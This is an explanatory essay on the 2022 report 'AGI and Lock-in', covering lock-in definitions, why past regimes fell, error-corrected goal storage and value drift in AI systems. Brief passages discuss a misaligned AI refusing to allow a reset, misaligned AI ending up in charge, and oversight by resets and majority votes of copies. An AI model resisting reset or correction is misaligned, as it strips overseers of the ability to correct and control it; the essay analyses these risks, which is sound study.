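# Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's "AGI and Lock-in" and why past regimes did not last

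## What the report claims and what it means by lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022) is a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how long an institution could last in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any work a human can. Many rulers have wanted their order to last for ever, and none has managed it. The authors argue that AGI would change this by letting people with enough power and money build an institution that pursues almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their claim is about what is technically feasible. They say much less about how likely anyone is to do this or whether it would be good.

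### Origins

Riedel, a physicist, began working on the subject while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, with some input from Shulman, who had already written on brain emulation and space settlement. He wrote fifty pages of notes and posted them unfinished on his website as *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters in early 2023 how the notes led to the report. The philosopher William MacAskill was discussing value lock-in in his book *What We Owe the Future* and wanted a finished version to cite. Riedel had no time to write one, but he and Shulman, who contributed many of the report's ideas, were happy to be co-authors, so they looked for someone else to do the writing and found Finnveden. He did most of it as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and had moved to Open Philanthropy by the time the report came out.

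The authors posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022. This is the safest date to use because Forethought, the research organisation that now hosts the text, gives two different dates, 8 October 2022 on its page about Finnveden and 12 October 2023 on its copy of the report.

Like MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, needed such a document. He had written a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) admitted that his treatment of this part was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only a link to Riedel's notes. He thought lock-in would raise the stakes, but that even if it were impossible, this would still be the last century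 in which humans could shape the handover to a world run by something very unlike them, so the series did not depend on it.

Karnofsky also sorted the long-run future into three kinds. In the first, governments fix whatever features of their societies they like. In the second, military competition never ends, and the hardest-working and most aggressive beings fill the galaxy, which is a predictable outcome even though nobody chose it. In the third, the future stays open, perhaps because somebody deliberately kept it that way.

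### Five pictures of the future

Finnveden and colleagues begin from a similar but longer list, of claims that a person might make about the next million years and beyond:

- A. Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- B. Intelligent life will spread through the stars, and natural selection will quickly turn it into whatever reproduces best.
- C. Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
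- D. Nothing will ever settle. At no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- E. It is possible to make many features of society stable for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that the long run depends on what happens early on.

"AGI and Lock-in" defends E. Under A, B and C, the outcome is already more or less fixed, and under D it will never be fixed. Under E, the outcome is still open but could become fixed fairly soon, at least compared with the trillions of years that life might have left.

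E is a weaker claim than the other four because it is about what could happen, while they predict what will. A person can therefore hold E and still expect one of the others. The authors accept this. They find D unlikely but think one could reasonably argue for any of the endings in A, B or C. E conflicts only with C, and only if honest moral inquiry would lead every society to the same conclusions wherever it began. In that case, the authors concede, E would hold only for institutions that refused to carry out some of that inquiry.

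Their case for E consists of three assertions, all of which take AGI as given.

The first is that people will be able to preserve detailed and subtle goals far into the future without losing anything. Writing already lets the dead influence the living, but it stores little information, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With AGI, an institution could store a mind and consult it. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer) or an AI system that had spent years questioning the founders about difficult cases. Spare copies and digital error correction would keep it intact. The goal could be almost anything, and the report's examples include keeping political decisions democratic, banning certain weapons and making sure that some religion receives its due reverence.

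The paper's second claim is that, with enough investment, it will be feasible to build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue a stored goal competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the goal itself requires them to stop. A stored goal has no effect unless someone acts on it, and institutions today have to delegate that work to humans, who have aims of their own. Using AGI systems instead requires solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and preventing those goals from drifting over very long periods.

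The third claim concerns threats from outside the institution. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that if most of the leading economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution of this kind and equipped it to fight off attackers, it could last for at least millions of years. This assumes a lot, and the claim does not cover how such an agreement would come about.

### What the terms mean

"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The authors note in a footnote that "all" is slightly too strong, since every cognitive task plus every economically relevant robotic one would be enough, and perhaps more than enough. They deliberately assume about human-level ability and don't rely on superintelligence, though Finnveden told Future Matters that he expects the first system to meet the definition to be well above humans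 at most things. They also don't claim that lasting institutions become feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop. As for timing, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

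Stability is a very high probability that an institution or other feature of the world will persist for a very long time. Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the world has far fewer probable long-run outcomes than before. In both definitions, Finnveden means the probability that a highly informed and reasonable observer would assign, so a dictator's certainty that his regime will last forever does not make it locked in.

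Global value lock-in matters most to the argument. It occurs when only some of the values a civilisation might have come to hold remain possible in practice, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt others. Powerful actors may still disagree with each other within that set. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts as long as the civilisation does, but the authors also use "lock-in" for something shorter, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is. For example, values that lasted a billion years until a meeting with aliens changed them would qualify.

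The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term prospects. For Ord, it happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this wording because it depends on who is able to do what, which has no clear answer in the scenarios that interest them. For example, AI officials might have full authority to rewrite the constitution but a fixed desire, given to them by their designers, not to. They could change it in the sense that they have the authority, but that sense is irrelevant to predicting the next million years.

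The definitions give different results in two cases. The first is human extinction. Under the probabilistic definition, extinction is clearly a lock-in because it rules out every long-run outcome that includes humans (leaving aside the chance that somebody later recreates them). It is also a global value lock-in if AI systems with fixed goals outlive us, but not if nothing intelligent survives, because then no powerful actors are left to hold any values. Ord's wording fits extinction less well because it assumes a civilisation with a future and somebody who might try to change it, and a dead planet has neither. One could say that change is impossible where nobody exists to make it, but that stretches the phrase.

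The second case is a democracy so well defended against coups and invasions that only its own voters can change it. On Ord's definition, whether it is locked in depends on whose abilities count, since the voters have the power to change it and a would-be dictator does not. The probabilistic definition applies to each feature of the democracy separately. Voting itself is locked in if the voters are very unlikely ever to give it up, but tax policy is not locked in as long as they keep changing their minds about it. If, after centuries of debate, the voters have heard every argument they can think of and settled their views, their policies are locked in too, even though nobody has lost any power to change them.

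Finnveden accepted that last result when he spoke to Future Matters, and it shows a weakness that he and his co-authors concede in the report. Their definition does not distinguish between rashly imposing one person's current best guess on everybody and the settled view of a thoughtful society whose members would still listen to a new argument. Ord's definition handles this better, because the thoughtful society can still change course if it wants to. Although the probabilistic definition works well for forecasting, it is a poor guide to what to hope for.

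### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident in some of the three parts of their argument than in others. The claims about preserving goals and defending an established institution both seem "solid" to them. They are less certain that AI systems can be given the right goals and will keep them. They know of many reasons why AI could have steadier values than humans, and of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They conclude that an institution could "more likely than not" eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to. This uncertainty limits the whole argument. Finnveden told Future Matters that the third assertion, about defence, is more or less a consequence of the first two, so calling it "solid" can only mean that defence would succeed if the institution's own AI systems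 stayed loyal.

The authors are also less confident about longer periods. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long while completely stagnant, and one willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most situations that might lead it to change its values. To last billions or trillions of years, an institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun destroys it, which takes some technical progress. It might also meet aliens, which is the authors' greatest worry. There could be surprises in physics too, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think a trillion-year society is probably possible, and they consider the case robust enough to put a lower bound of 20% on that probability. These probabilities are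 for such a society being feasible, which is a weaker claim than that it will exist.

In the comments under the Forum post, Michael Plant asked how one can fear that aligned AI will fix our values for ever when many AI pessimists expect alignment to fail. Finnveden replied that the pessimists mostly agree with him that alignment is feasible. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, who holds that humanity could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but expects it to have neither. The reply resolves the apparent conflict, but alignment can be feasible and still fail. If it does, the authors think misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, and do not expect ordinary human politics to carry on.

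In the same thread, the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different objection. After Riedel reminded him that the report was mostly about technological feasibility, Dai replied that the expected loss of value mattered more. If the only workable method threw away 99% of the universe's potential value, he argued, that would be the important thing to know. He then partly withdrew the criticism because, although he already knew that lock-in was feasible at an extreme sacrifice, others might not. His original criticism was probably right. The authors are most confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth, but much of the support for that claim comes from the option of stopping all progress, which few founders would accept.

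Lock-in may not require extreme effort. Finnveden and colleagues describe elaborate precautions to show that stability is feasible at least under those conditions. They suggest that values might settle by default in a world where all the major inventions have been made, people no longer die of old age, and aligned AI is cheap and equally effective whatever its final goal. They are just as open to the possibility that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise.

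Stability is not bad in itself. The authors count locking in bad or inflexible values as a possible existential catastrophe, and Finnveden told Future Matters that it would be "a huge tragedy" if a few people permanently imposed their values on the world. But anyone who wants basic human rights or liberal democracy to survive for a very long time also wants stability. Karnofsky, who found lock-in scary by default, made the same exception for human rights. Finnveden and colleagues describe a plausibly good arrangement, an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting and moral reflection. Building one might require some of the techniques a tyrant would use. But if permanent tyranny is feasible, preventing it may require something equally durable.

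## Why past regimes did not last

No government has lasted ten thousand years, let alone a million. A sceptic could take this as strong evidence against Finnveden and colleagues, so they need to explain what ended past regimes and why it might not end future ones. They draw part of their answer from the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked a similar question about twentieth-century totalitarian states.

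### Caplan's dilemma

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether the short life of totalitarianism was "inherent or accidental". He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Such regimes pose little long-term danger if they are bound to fail quickly, but later ones might last much longer if the past failures were due to bad luck and avoidable mistakes.

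Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that past regimes ended by accident, though he admits there is little evidence and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy, and Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life. (He says there was no serious internal opposition, which omits the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing.) Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Caplan also rejects the idea that communism ended because it had become unworkable. Party rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. New leaders began it because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

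This makes succession the weak point. Successors often did not share the party's aims, even though they had risen through it. Caplan explains this mainly by the existence of freer countries, where people were obviously richer and happier. News of this leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see it for themselves. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk to themselves. So a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or become dangerously weak. Caplan summarised this dilemma on Econlib (2005) while he was writing the chapter.

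A regime could escape this dilemma if no free societies remained, or if technology solved the succession problem, for example by keeping the leader alive. Caplan adds that ordinary authoritarian governments hardly face the dilemma. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel without losing faith, and such governments have historically been quite durable.

### Four causes of change

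Finnveden and colleagues attribute two claims to Caplan. The first, which they list under foreign intervention, is that Soviet party members lost faith when they saw richer societies. The second, which they list under aging and death, is that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Caplan treats these as parts of one process, in which contact with the outside world creates doubters and succession puts them in charge. Listing them separately obscures his suggestion that dealing with either one might be enough to preserve a regime.

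Caplan writes about totalitarian states and treats their survival as a catastrophe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask more broadly why sovereign governments of every kind, including empires and city-states, have been unstable, because their claim covers institutions with almost any goal. A democracy, for example, has no dictator to replace, but its values still shift as new generations of voters take over from old ones.

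"AGI and Lock-in" cites foreign intervention as one reason past regimes did not last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was conquered after 12 years, and the Aztec empire had existed for about a century when the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign pressure, and the paper's argument requires only that such a government is feasible.

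Aging and death make regimes less stable because each new leader may have different views, and because people's values can change as they grow old. Medicine might eliminate human aging. AGI systems would not age, and with copies in many places they would not be vulnerable to accidents or assassins.

New technology can favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. A global value lock-in would have to prevent such society-wide changes in values. Such changes would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think these changes could stop sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction with different values to overtake it. They mention an exception, an institution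 that aims to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If an invention makes the population want a different government, the institution must give up one of those aims.

The fourth cause is internal rebellion, which "AGI and Lock-in" divides into two kinds. In a defection, soldiers or other essential supporters launch a coup or allow one that they could have stopped. In a revolt against loyal forces, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters oppose them throughout. AGI would have to prevent defections by replacing the people who might defect, and revolts by making the regime much stronger than its population.

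Coups were long the biggest danger to dictators, but *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, describes a shift towards popular protest. Their *After Putin* (2022) found that, among leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power after the Cold War, revolts ousted 24% and coups 10%. But the outcome of a revolt usually depends on whether the security forces protect the leader. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan ordered violence against protesters in 2005, his forces obeyed, and he ruled until he died. In Burkina Faso, the army and police turned on Blaise Compaoré's government in 2011, and he resigned amid mass protests three years later. A regime whose forces could not defect would therefore be safe from many revolts as well as coups.

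### How much succession matters

Caplan puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. More data exist on succession than on the other causes, and they seem at first to count against him. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, used databases of political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they did not age. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that they would rule about four years longer, on an average of roughly 12. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers a leader's risk of losing power at any given time. He said that most dictators are brought down by the dangerous people around them and that relatively few die of natural causes.

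An average cannot settle this disagreement, because one ruler who never left would matter more than hundreds who each stayed four extra years. Sandberg's model gives some reason to worry about such a ruler. A new dictator faces a high risk of losing power, which falls as he gets rid of his competitors and much later slowly rises again, partly because he is aging. Old age plays a much bigger part in removing leaders who reach the safe middle period. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death in office was the most common exit among leaders who had ruled for 20 years or more, at 31%. Among personalist rulers (those who have concentrated power in their own hands) who were also at least 65, it was 50%. The other half left in some other way, so an end to aging would not make the typical strongman permanent. But if 2% of dictators could hold on for a thousand years by staying young, they alone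 would add 20 years to the average, and no model fitted to rulers with ordinary lifespans could reliably detect them.

Longer lives may already be having an effect. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He finds that medical progress and dictators' improved methods of keeping power explain the rise better than dictators taking office later in life.

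Autocratic regimes have usually survived a leader's natural death in office. For *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary on the website Good Authority, the regime survived to the following year in 87% of cases and for five years in 76%. After all other kinds of exit, including coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Another article by the same pair, which Madan reposted as *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, reports a survival rate of 92%. It covers the years to 2014 but gives no time period for survival, so the 87% figure is the better one to use.

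Their explanation is that a leader who dies in office leaves behind an elite that had chosen to support him. Its members would risk their own privileges by fighting over the succession, so they tend to agree on a replacement. But comparing these deaths with other exits exaggerates how safe they are for the regime. Many coups and revolts are attempts to bring down the regime, which helps explain why fewer regimes survive them. Leaders who die in office have also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for other leaders, so they have had more time to consolidate their regimes. A fairer test would compare them with equally established leaders who did not die that year.

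An 87% chance of surviving a leader's death is poor over the periods that matter for lock-in. If each leader rules for 16 years until death, a regime faces about 60 handovers in a thousand years, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 4,000. Dictatorships with strong parties or politically active militaries do better, since only 6% of them collapsed when the leader died, compared with 22% of highly personal ones. But a 94% chance at each handover still gives only about a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years. This calculation is crude, because a regime that has survived ten handovers is probably sturdier than a new one. Still, a risk that political scientists can reasonably call small would be far too large for an institution meant to last a million years.

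### Leader, regime and ideology

A regime can continue after its leader leaves power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown*, built a data set of 280 autocratic regimes to distinguish the end of a regime from the end of a leader's tenure and to record what follows when a regime falls. They note that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. Ideology needs separate treatment because the same group can keep power under the same rules but use it for different ends.

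This happened in the Soviet Union. Stalin died in 1953 and the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years, so by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's measure the regime survived his death easily. But Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and allowed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to publish some of his work. Caplan argues that this demoralised loyal communists, who now heard from their own party that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 suppressed this criticism of Stalin but did not bring back mass murder or large-scale slave labour. By the 1980s the party struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead it. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, his moderate reforms snowballed, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

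Caplan and the political scientists can therefore both be right. An elite that unites after a leader's death is protecting its own position, and it may be willing to drop the dead leader's policies. The change in ideology can also eventually bring down the regime, but in the Soviet case this took decades, far longer than the five years that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz followed. Their 79 cases are also not a direct test of Caplan's dilemma, because most were ordinary dictators, whom he thinks it barely affects.

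Caplan believes the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hardliners for leader in 1985. This assumes the Politburo could tell who was a hardliner. Caplan concedes that perhaps no one could have foreseen Khrushchev's break with Stalinism, and he regards secret sceptics inside the party as the real threat to such regimes.

In China the ideology changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of Maoism in daily life, in effect privatised farming and moved towards a market economy. The party that Mao led still governs fifty years later, perhaps partly because it abandoned so much of what he wanted. This was a success for anyone who wanted to keep the party in power, but a defeat for committed Maoists, whose goals a value lock-in would have had to preserve.

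Some broader evidence suggests that a change of leader alters what a surviving regime does. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after long personalist rule. They caution that this may just be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of such a leader's time in office. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so a systematic change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found such changes, most strongly in autocracies, and signs of an effect on monetary policy. Growth is a poor stand-in for ideology, but these results make it harder to believe that elites keep everything as it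 was. Elites do sometimes keep a great deal, though. Madan records that when Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria in 2000 and began political reforms, influential figures from his father's regime blocked them.

North Korea is hard to reconcile with the view that succession weakens ideology. Power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, with a far richer and freer Korea next door, and neither heir turned against the system he inherited the way Khrushchev and Deng did. The state is already older than the Soviet Union was when it collapsed. Caplan, who calls North Korea a "hermit kingdom", can explain some of this, because he expects isolation to keep successors loyal for a few generations. But Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so isolation cannot explain his loyalty. A better explanation may be that an heir who rules because of his descent undermines himself if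 he denounces his father.

Caplan also predicted that stronger neighbours would eventually overwhelm a hermit state. North Korea's nuclear weapons make any such attempt much more dangerous, and Caplan's chapter helps to explain how so poor a country could get them. He writes that totalitarian states are good at goals they can reach by mobilising resources, and gives Stalin's bomb as an example. But North Korea has handed power to a new leader only twice, and in January 2024 Kim Jong Un gave up an important goal that his father and grandfather had both pursued, reunification with the South.

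### How far history counts against stability

Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible, because the four causes they identify might matter much less in future. This seems right. The death of every past ruler, for example, is weak evidence about an institution whose officials do not die. But the argument only answers an objection, and does not show that such an institution would work, let alone that anyone will build one.

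"AGI and Lock-in" also says that its list is not meant to be exhaustive, and that something missing from it might still operate in a world with AGI. Caplan opens his argument by quoting George Orwell's list of how ruling groups fall. It includes conquest, revolt and a ruling class's loss of self-confidence, and Orwell thought that the rulers' attitude mattered most in the end. Caplan traces that loss of confidence mainly to comparison with freer countries, but people can also change their minds because of an argument or an experience at home. If AGI systems could change theirs in the same way, an institution might be safe from invasion, death and rebellion and still come to pursue something its founders never wanted.

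## Whether AGI could keep an institution's goals from changing

Even if AGI systems avoided old age and assassination, their goals might still change. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could prevent this if it stored its goal without loss, built AI systems that shared the goal, and corrected any system that strayed from it. Of these three steps, they make the strongest case for storing the goal and the weakest for correcting drift.

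### Storing a goal

A stored mind could answer new questions, which a text such as the Bible cannot do. An emulation of a founder would do this most directly, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a newly designed AGI could do so too if it understood the institution's purpose and had enough data about the founders to predict their views on questions they never considered.

Either mind would be a file on a computer, so preserving it means preserving bits. The simplest method is to store multiple copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the value most of them hold. The bit then survives unless more than half of its copies flip between two resets.

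In the comments on the Forum post, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) free of errors for a billion years with 99% confidence. Finnveden took an error rate for ordinary computer memory, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed daily resets:

- With one copy, a bit should flip about 5.5 times in a billion years (3.65 × 10¹¹ days). Its chance of never flipping is e^(−5.5), or 0.4%, and that is for a single bit.
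- With three copies, two must flip on the same day. The chance of this is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² per day, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the whole period. But a petabyte has so many bits that about two million of them would still go wrong.
- With five copies, three must flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. The entire petabyte now survives with a probability of about 99.99%.

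An earthquake or a careless technician could still destroy a whole site. Finnveden therefore modeled five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and assumed that someone replaces a failed site within a day. The chance that the five sites never all fail on the same day in a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, but codes more efficient than plain repetition could make that much lower.

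This calculation multiplies small probabilities together, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Suppose a common cause destroyed all five sites at once every hundred million years on average. The chance of surviving a billion years would then be e^(−10), or about 0.005%, even if the sites never failed separately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but a bad one for larger events.

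Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that gave 96% of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it might if it did this for every bit it ever produced, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources. He also suspected that random errors would act more like cancer than like a gentle change of values, splitting a civilisation into squabbling factions. In that case its rivals would want error correction too, whether or not they cared about their values. Trammell still worried that an institution without rivals might accept some drift in return for ten times the storage. Finnveden thought most would have enough resources not to, but granted that one that cared less about the distant future might.

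### The easier alignment problem

Emulations could carry out a stored mind's decisions and would have human goals in full detail. But each copy might care about its own happiness more than anyone else's, and humans change their values for many reasons. Finnveden and colleagues therefore concentrate on newly designed AGI, which they also expect to arrive first. They count a system as aligned if it is at least as good at pursuing the goal as a capable and highly motivated human, and if it fails only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution.

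Finnveden and colleagues admit that alignment may be very hard, but argue that lock-in needs only a simpler version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban unaligned AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years studying how one of them works. The systems' values would also need only to be close to the founders'. An AI that enforced a ban on certain weapons could differ from its makers on some edge cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. Founders might prefer permanent rule by a system that mostly shared their values to rule by a long series of human successors.

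The second of these measures, the ban on competitors, depends on timing. An institution can use slow, resource-intensive methods only once it dominates, and it may not get that far if others deploy unaligned AGI first. "AGI and Lock-in" concedes that there might then be no time left to solve the problem. Approximate values are also risky, because a lock-in would make a small initial error permanent, whereas human successors could correct it.

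"AGI and Lock-in" proposes to prevent drift partly by resetting AI systems. Michael Plant, who objected that the paper's claims clash with widespread pessimism about alignment, also pointed out that pessimists doubt anyone could switch a powerful AI off and on again. Finnveden's answer, that most pessimists accept that alignment is feasible, applies here too, provided the system is aligned before anyone relies on resets. Resetting can help keep an aligned system aligned, but a misaligned one may not allow the reset.

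### How a faultless system could drift

Digital error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it doesn't prevent the program from learning something that changes its goals. Finnveden and colleagues list several things that change human values, including hunger, age and social pressure, and suggest that evolution gave them this effect because it was useful. Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could reduce or remove such effects in an AGI, but it would still have to learn new facts and rules of thumb to do its job. If its goals are closely tied to the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of that learning might change them.

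Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An institution founded to keep political decisions democratic might have to decide whether ten thousand copies of one emulated voter get ten thousand votes. Either answer could be faithful to the goal or depart from it.

Jim Buhler, another commenter, asked whether lock-in would happen by default, without a special institution, if an AGI's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its cognition. Finnveden largely agreed. He said that someone could then store the file containing the values with enough redundancy, and most of the report's discussion of drift would become irrelevant. He had mainly been imagining a messier case when he wrote the report, in which goals and cognition are not so cleanly separate.

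Some current AI agents have a written statement of their values, but it is only one influence on what they do. In a preliminary experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced an agent's cautious self-description with one that favoured quick, confident answers, let it build up memories, and then restored the original text. The agent kept much of its new manner. Agents that are allowed to edit such statements do so. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a first reading suggested that agents made their statements longer and more specific to the task. In *MicroVerse* (2026), Ng, Joshi and colleagues followed 25 simulated characters who could rewrite their own moral boundaries. Of the 111 boundaries the characters added, 27 were about not deceiving themselves. The researchers caution that a revised self-description does not prove a lasting change in values or conduct.

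### The remedies and their price

An institution could respond to messy goals by giving the most control to the systems that have changed least. Finnveden and colleagues suggest returning AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state whenever a job doesn't require long experience. When it does, less experienced copies could supervise the work and block anything catastrophic. To settle a hard question of interpretation, the institution could start several fresh copies of the stored mind, brief each differently, let them discuss it, and take a majority vote.

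Fresh copies would also help to detect drift. Something has probably gone wrong if an experienced system reaches a conclusion that its earlier self, given a fair summary, would reject because it breaks a rule the earlier self never wanted broken. The same is true if the copies' verdict depends on the order in which they heard the arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would rather have most systems defer to a central interpreter than apply their own understanding of a complex goal. Systems can then ask the interpreter when they are unsure, and distant branches are less likely to develop conflicting interpretations.

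"AGI and Lock-in" acknowledges that these methods raise ethical problems. Repeatedly resetting human minds would be seriously wrong, and doing the same to AI systems might be too. An institution could also use the methods to suppress an honest change of mind as easily as a corruption.

An institution could refuse to consider an argument that keeps causing trouble. It could also halt philosophy altogether or, in the extreme case, technology. Wei Dai doubted that this would work. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would be twice as efficient. The new design in fact produces something else, but all the civilisation's AIs share the flaw in reasoning that makes the argument convincing, so a vote would not help.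 Locking in one specific design would not help either, because that design might be poor. Dai also could not see how to build a filter that reliably blocked bad reasoning when its builders might have the same flaw.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He said it is an open question how reliably a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values would do so, though it could repeat the process under different conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that a competent, open-minded civilisation with unlimited time would get things right. He said the filter could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs sticking to narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none doing anything resembling ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea.

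Dai asked whether anyone could stop philosophy and keep technology, since new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. The emulated voters are an example. A cautious institution would probably have to give up much of both, which strengthens Dai's point that what lock-in would sacrifice matters more than whether it is feasible.

An institution that keeps philosophising might also change its goals because correct reasoning leads it to new ones. "AGI and Lock-in" concedes that moral views could converge. This could happen because there are moral truths to find, or because of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, the argument that agents have reason to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a vast universe. Refusing such inquiry would be safer for a dominant institution than for the totalitarian states in Caplan's dilemma, because it has no neighbour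 to overtake it while it stagnates.

### Whether copies err independently

Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority voting only against drift that is "effectively random", where copies of an AI model drift in different directions. Recent experiments suggest that copies of a model rarely err in different directions.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. When they put the same question to one model several times, its errors coincided almost perfectly (the median correlation was 1.00), and a majority vote of three was barely better than a single vote. Mixing models helped, but the correlation between openly available models from different families still averaged about 0.6. In the paper's simplest model, a panel's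 error rate falls towards Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the panel grows, where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If members are right 80% of the time, an infinitely large panel errs about 14% of the time when the correlation is 0.6, and never when errors are independent.

The same thing happens with questions of interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

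Briefing the copies differently should make them more varied. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, though it also found that 18 of 30 agents starting work together gave a branch of code the same name. But copies with different information have to share it. When Anthropic divided the decisive facts among four agents, groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of more capable systems may well match the single agent.

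Similarity also has an advantage, because if all copies behave alike, testing one reveals a lot about the rest. The institution's safety would then depend on how good its tests were, and adding more copies would do little to make it safer.

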